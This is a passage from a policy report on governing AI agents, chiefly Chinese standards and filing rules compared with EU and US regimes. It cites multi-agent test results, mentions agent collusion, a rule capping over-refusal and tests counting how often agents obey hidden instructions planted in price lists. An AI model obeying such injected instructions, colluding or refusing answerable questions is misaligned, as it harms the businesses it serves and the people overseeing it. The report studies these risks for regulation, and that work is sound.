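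The group bookings are closest to the double toner order. Across four models, the user's special request reached the agent that placed the order in 94 to 99 percent of runs, but that agent had the message in view when it placed the order in only 47 to 67 percent. Opus 5 teams that had failed met the request in 45.5 percent of reruns with no changes. That rose to 73.1 percent when the platform blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference, at 47.4 percent, presumably because the lead could still check out too early.

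The resources were simulated, and models judged whether agents had consent or made things up. These judgements weren't checked against human ones. But the researchers scored the main outcomes from the logs, so the gaps in the table don't depend on the models' judgements.

### What the standards cover and what they miss

Chinese and Western documents cover impersonation and excessive permissions best. OWASP's scoring system for agent weaknesses includes both, along with cascading failures, the exploitation of multiple agents and untraceable actions. NIST's planned overlay for multi-agent systems will probably be strongest on access, records and monitoring, because it adapts a general security catalogue.

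Srinivasan and colleagues also summarise a 2025 classification by Hammond and colleagues. It lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion, none of which requires an intruder. TC260's draft and OWASP's list are much better suited to finding an intruder than two sensible rules that clash.

Singapore has the most useful advice on testing. Its framework recommends testing agents together as well as individually, and the sepsis results support this. For agents that make transactions, GovTech, the government's technology agency, suggests logging every request that leads up to a transaction and running fraud detection on the agent's own decisions. A check for two orders of the same product on the same morning would have caught the double order.

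| Finding | Nearest provision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Teams can be less safe than single agents | Singapore's advice to test agents together; CAICT's collaboration test | A published safety threshold for a whole team |
| Nobody takes charge of safety | Singapore's advice to make particular people accountable | An agent with the job and power to check the whole task |
| Agents commit before reading messages | TC260's draft, which covers tool calls | A stated rule that they must read pending messages first |
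| Agents with the same information make the same choice | The June guide's call to monitor group behaviour | A way to monitor agents that belong to many companies |

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which draws on a 2026 Paris workshop with the Brookings Institution, goes further, concluding that current governance frameworks are not equipped for system-level risks among agents. The foundation exists to promote work on this subject, so it has a reason to stress the gap, but the table largely supports its view.

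Existing bodies could fill some of the gaps without new laws. TC260 could add a rule on unread messages to its draft, and CAICT could publish safety results for teams of agents. The remedy that worked best within one company is harder to apply to the toner market, because two competing suppliers can't appoint a common agent to set their prices without forming an illegal cartel. They could safely share narrower facts, such as whether a payment is on hold or a customer has cancelled an order, and China's interconnection standards already provide a common format for agents to send them.

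## How far the Chinese rules bind

Most Chinese documents on agents are voluntary. If TC260 told agents to read pending messages before paying, for example, the purchasing agent's developer could legally ignore the instruction. These documents may be only advice, which companies will follow when it suits them. Or regulators may use them to judge whether companies comply with binding laws, in which case a company that ignores them takes a real risk.

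### Advice or yardstick

Chinese law firmly supports the first reading. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and departmental rules can create penalties, so a regulator can't fine a company simply for not following a practice guide or a GB/Z document.

Competition also discourages companies from following voluntary rules. CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation of the 2025 standard on generative AI, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration". Agent developers work in much the same market, so one that spends two weeks checking each plug-in may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

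The second reading starts from how vague the binding laws are. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to take technical measures against attacks, but it doesn't specify whether an agent may hold a payment credential with no daily cap. An inspector needs some standard to judge a company by, and TC260's July guide is more specific than the law. The law scholar Wen Yuheng made the same point about Framework 3.0 to CCTV News.

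Some lawyers already treat the guidance as close to compulsory. Legal 500 tells companies that, after the interconnection series, they must build permission management, behaviour auditing and traceable decisions into their agents, although the series has only GB/Z status. This is evidence of what lawyers advise, not of what regulators have punished, and lawyers have some reason to stress risk.

Both readings can be right at different times. A company can treat a guide as advice until it needs a regulator's approval, which may then depend on whether it followed the guide. This has already happened with generative AI.

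### How guidance on generative AI became a test for filing

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. The measures call for lawful training data and safe output but set no pass marks.

TC260 published the pass marks on 29 February 2024 in TC260-003, a technical document that ranked below a national standard. Providers applying to file were to assess their service against it and submit the results. A provider had to write at least 2,000 test questions, give the model at least 1,000 of them chosen at random, and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should not answer. It could refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer, which stopped providers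 from passing with a model that refused almost everything.

The text then became a draft national standard, which ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) dates to May 2024.

| Date | Step | Formal status |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2023 | The interim measures take effect, with a duty to file | Binding |
| 29 February 2024 | TC260 issues its technical document | Guidance |
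| 17 May 2024 | A draft national standard goes out for comment | Draft |
| 25 April 2025 | SAMR and SAC issue the standard, GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended |
| 1 November 2025 | The standard takes effect | Recommended |

The guidance took 20 months to become a national standard in force, and that standard is still only recommended. In practice, the filing procedure gave it force. A provider that disregarded TC260's tests would not have been fined for that alone, but it would have struggled to complete its filing.

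Filing now covers a large part of the industry. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed it, and local offices had registered another 955 applications that call a filed model, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Applications must prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number, so customers can check its status. Foreign companies file too. Apple Intelligence was one of seven on-phone services that completed filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

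Agents have no equivalent filing procedure yet. CAC's latest announcement gives separate counts for on-phone and humanlike services, but not for agents. An agent that chats with the public may have to file as a generative AI service. The purchasing agent probably wouldn't, because ordering toner is unlikely to influence public opinion. TC260's July guide therefore lacks the filing procedure that gave its earlier guidance force.

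In October 2026 the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the senior body above CAC, issued a plan for digital development to 2030, Xinhua reported. The plan calls for better assessment and filing of agents, on-device models and humanlike services, according to Zhao Jingwu (2026), a law scholar at Beihang University writing in Legal Daily. It also promises basic legislation on AI, Beijing News reported.

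If CAC does require agents to file, it will need a test, and TC260 has the most relevant material. The old pass marks would be too lenient for agents, though. A chatbot may still be useful if 100 of its 1,000 answers are poor, but nobody should let an agent make payments if it obeys 100 out of 1,000 hidden instructions.

### The planned mandatory standard

The most important step towards binding rules is a planned mandatory national standard on the security of agent applications. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) approved the project on 27 June 2026 in its *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026). The agent standard is first on a list of 29 projects, most of them for physical products such as woodworking machines and electric wheelchairs. CAC is responsible for it and TC260 manages the work. The drafters are China Mobile, the standards institute CESI and the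 computer emergency team CNCERT.

SAC allowed 18 months for the standard, the longest period for any of the 29 projects, so it is due around the end of 2027. Companies would then probably get time to adapt before it takes effect. China's mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content took effect six months after publication, and with a similar gap the agent standard would take effect in mid-2028. SAC also ordered an English version, which should help foreign developers.

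The standard will cover agent products and services for the public. According to the People's Posts and Telecommunications News, the drafters are supposed to turn broad safety limits into technical requirements that a laboratory can test, and regulators will be able to rely on the results for supervision and market access. The Standardization Law bans selling, importing or providing a product or service that fails a mandatory standard, so a failed test could take an agent off the market.

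Whether the standard would cover the purchasing agent depends on what "the public" means. An agent that the company built for its own staff would probably fall outside it. A developer that sells the same agent online to any business that signs up would have a weaker case for being outside it. The drafters could settle this by defining the term in one sentence, and developers of business software have good reason to ask for that when TC260 publishes a draft for comment.

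### Compulsory identity codes

According to SESEC, SAC intends to make the identity code standards mandatory once pilot users have tested them and provided enough feedback, but has given no date. SAC issues guiding documents first to build consensus quickly and mark out compliance boundaries early, a method it calls agile standardisation. The voluntary stage is therefore a trial period for identity codes, and a developer that waits for the mandatory version may have to redesign its product in a hurry.

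SAC has not said whether its planned standards on auditing agents and on transactions between them will be mandatory. An audit standard could affect the purchasing agent's owner more than an identity code would, because good audit records could show why the agent bought the wrong toner.

MIIT has moved faster than SAC by using its licensing power. Under its November notice, phone makers may have to adopt the codes before any mandatory standard exists. As with generative AI, a voluntary text gained force when a regulator tied it to an approval companies need.

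### Fines under the Cybersecurity Law

Until the mandatory standard arrives, regulators have to punish unsafe agents under general laws. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a new article on AI, but Legal 500 notes that it contains no detailed compliance duties. Fines therefore depend on older duties, such as preventing intrusions and keeping logs. Article 61 sets these amounts for ordinary network operators:

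| What happened | Fine for the company | Fine for the people directly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| It neglected its security duties | A warning, and possibly 10,000 to 50,000 yuan | None |
| It refused to correct the fault, or the fault harmed network security | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| The harm was serious, such as a large data leak | 500,000 to 2 million yuan | 50,000 to 200,000 yuan |
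| The harm was especially serious, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions | 2 million to 10 million yuan | 200,000 to 1 million yuan |

If the purchasing agent's owner kept no logs and ran it with administrator rights, and an attacker used it to get into the company's network, the owner could be fined up to 500,000 yuan. A developer that hosted the agent for thousands of companies and leaked all their data could face the penalties in the third row of the table.

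The top fine of 10 million yuan (about 1.4 million US dollars) is small for Tencent or Alibaba. Large companies risk bigger fines under the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover for serious violations. Losing permission to sell a phone would probably cost even more.

Either side could use TC260's guide in these cases. An inspector could cite it to show which precautions were available. An owner that had followed it could use its records to argue for leniency, since the Administrative Penalty Law exempts a party that can prove it was not at fault. The guide would still not be binding, but both uses would give a company a reason to follow it and keep records of doing so.

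It is less clear whom a regulator should punish. Zhao Jingwu points out that harm can result from a developer's design, a user's careless permissions or malicious text that a third party put on a web page. He proposes extending security duties from network operators to developers, providers, deployers and users, according to how much control each has over the risk. He also wants providers to explain in simple terms what a permission would let an agent do. That would be fair to the purchasing agent's owner, who may not know that "access to the browser" includes every account logged in there.

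### Enforcement so far

CAC is actively enforcing its AI rules. Its April 2026 campaign targeted missing filings, weak content review, poor control of training data, missing labels and false information, according to Legal 500. In June, CAC opened a platform where the public can report violations. The problems targeted in April can all occur with a chatbot, and Legal 500's survey of enforcement includes no case over an agent's action, such as an unauthorised payment.

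The best-known official actions involving agents did not enforce security standards against developers. The policy briefing *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* explains that the government blocked Meta's purchase of Manus under its foreign investment rules. In the notices about OpenClaw, officials told state bodies and banks what not to install but did not fine anyone for making the software.

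This leaves a gap in the evidence that regulators use the guidance as a yardstick. The most direct proof would be a published penalty in which a regulator cited TC260's agent guide to explain why a company's precautions fell short. However, the guide is only five months old, and regulators can press a company privately without publishing a decision. The generative AI case is good evidence that guidance can decide who gets approval, but much weaker evidence that it decides who gets fined.

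### Compared with the EU and the United States

The EU, by contrast, has binding duties but has postponed their start. The AI Act's requirements for listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, only weeks before China's mandatory agent standard is due. Most breaches of those requirements can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, far more than the maximum under China's Cybersecurity Law. But the purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk, so the Chinese standard could regulate an ordinary agent that the European requirements don't cover.

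European law also uses voluntary standards to judge compliance, but it states their legal effect. If a provider of a high-risk system follows an officially recognised standard, it is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. A provider may use another method but must then show that it works. Chinese companies have no such general presumption for TC260's guidance, so they have to guess how much weight an inspector will give it. This may lead cautious companies to follow all of it and bolder ones to follow very little.

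In the United States, the White House accord is voluntary, though its deadlines are near. A company that hasn't hired an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 faces embarrassment and perhaps political pressure, but the accord itself carries no legal penalty.

### How to tell whether a standard changed a product

A company's statement that it complies with a standard is poor evidence that the standard changed its product, because the product may have complied already. Stronger evidence would be a change that came after the standard, matched its specific wording and appeared only in the Chinese version. For example, if a developer sold the purchasing agent in both China and Singapore, and only the Chinese version gained an identity code in the GB/Z 185 format, the Chinese standard would be the most likely cause.

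Binding rules have already led to changes of this kind. ByteDance and Alibaba, for example, moved to disable customised humanlike agents. No equally clear example is known for a voluntary agent standard.

ByteDance's next phone is a good test of MIIT's notice, which conflicts with the Doubao assistant's current default. If the phone waits for developers to agree before operating their apps, ByteDance will have given up access it clearly wants. The phone's identity code would also show whether the voluntary interconnection series had an effect.

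Security needs a different test, because a new setting may not make an agent safer. CAICT could test versions of the same agent from before and after the mandatory standard, giving each one 1,000 price lists with hidden instructions, and publish how many each version obeyed. If the number fell from 100 to five, while the version sold abroad still obeyed about 100, the standard would have made the Chinese product safer.
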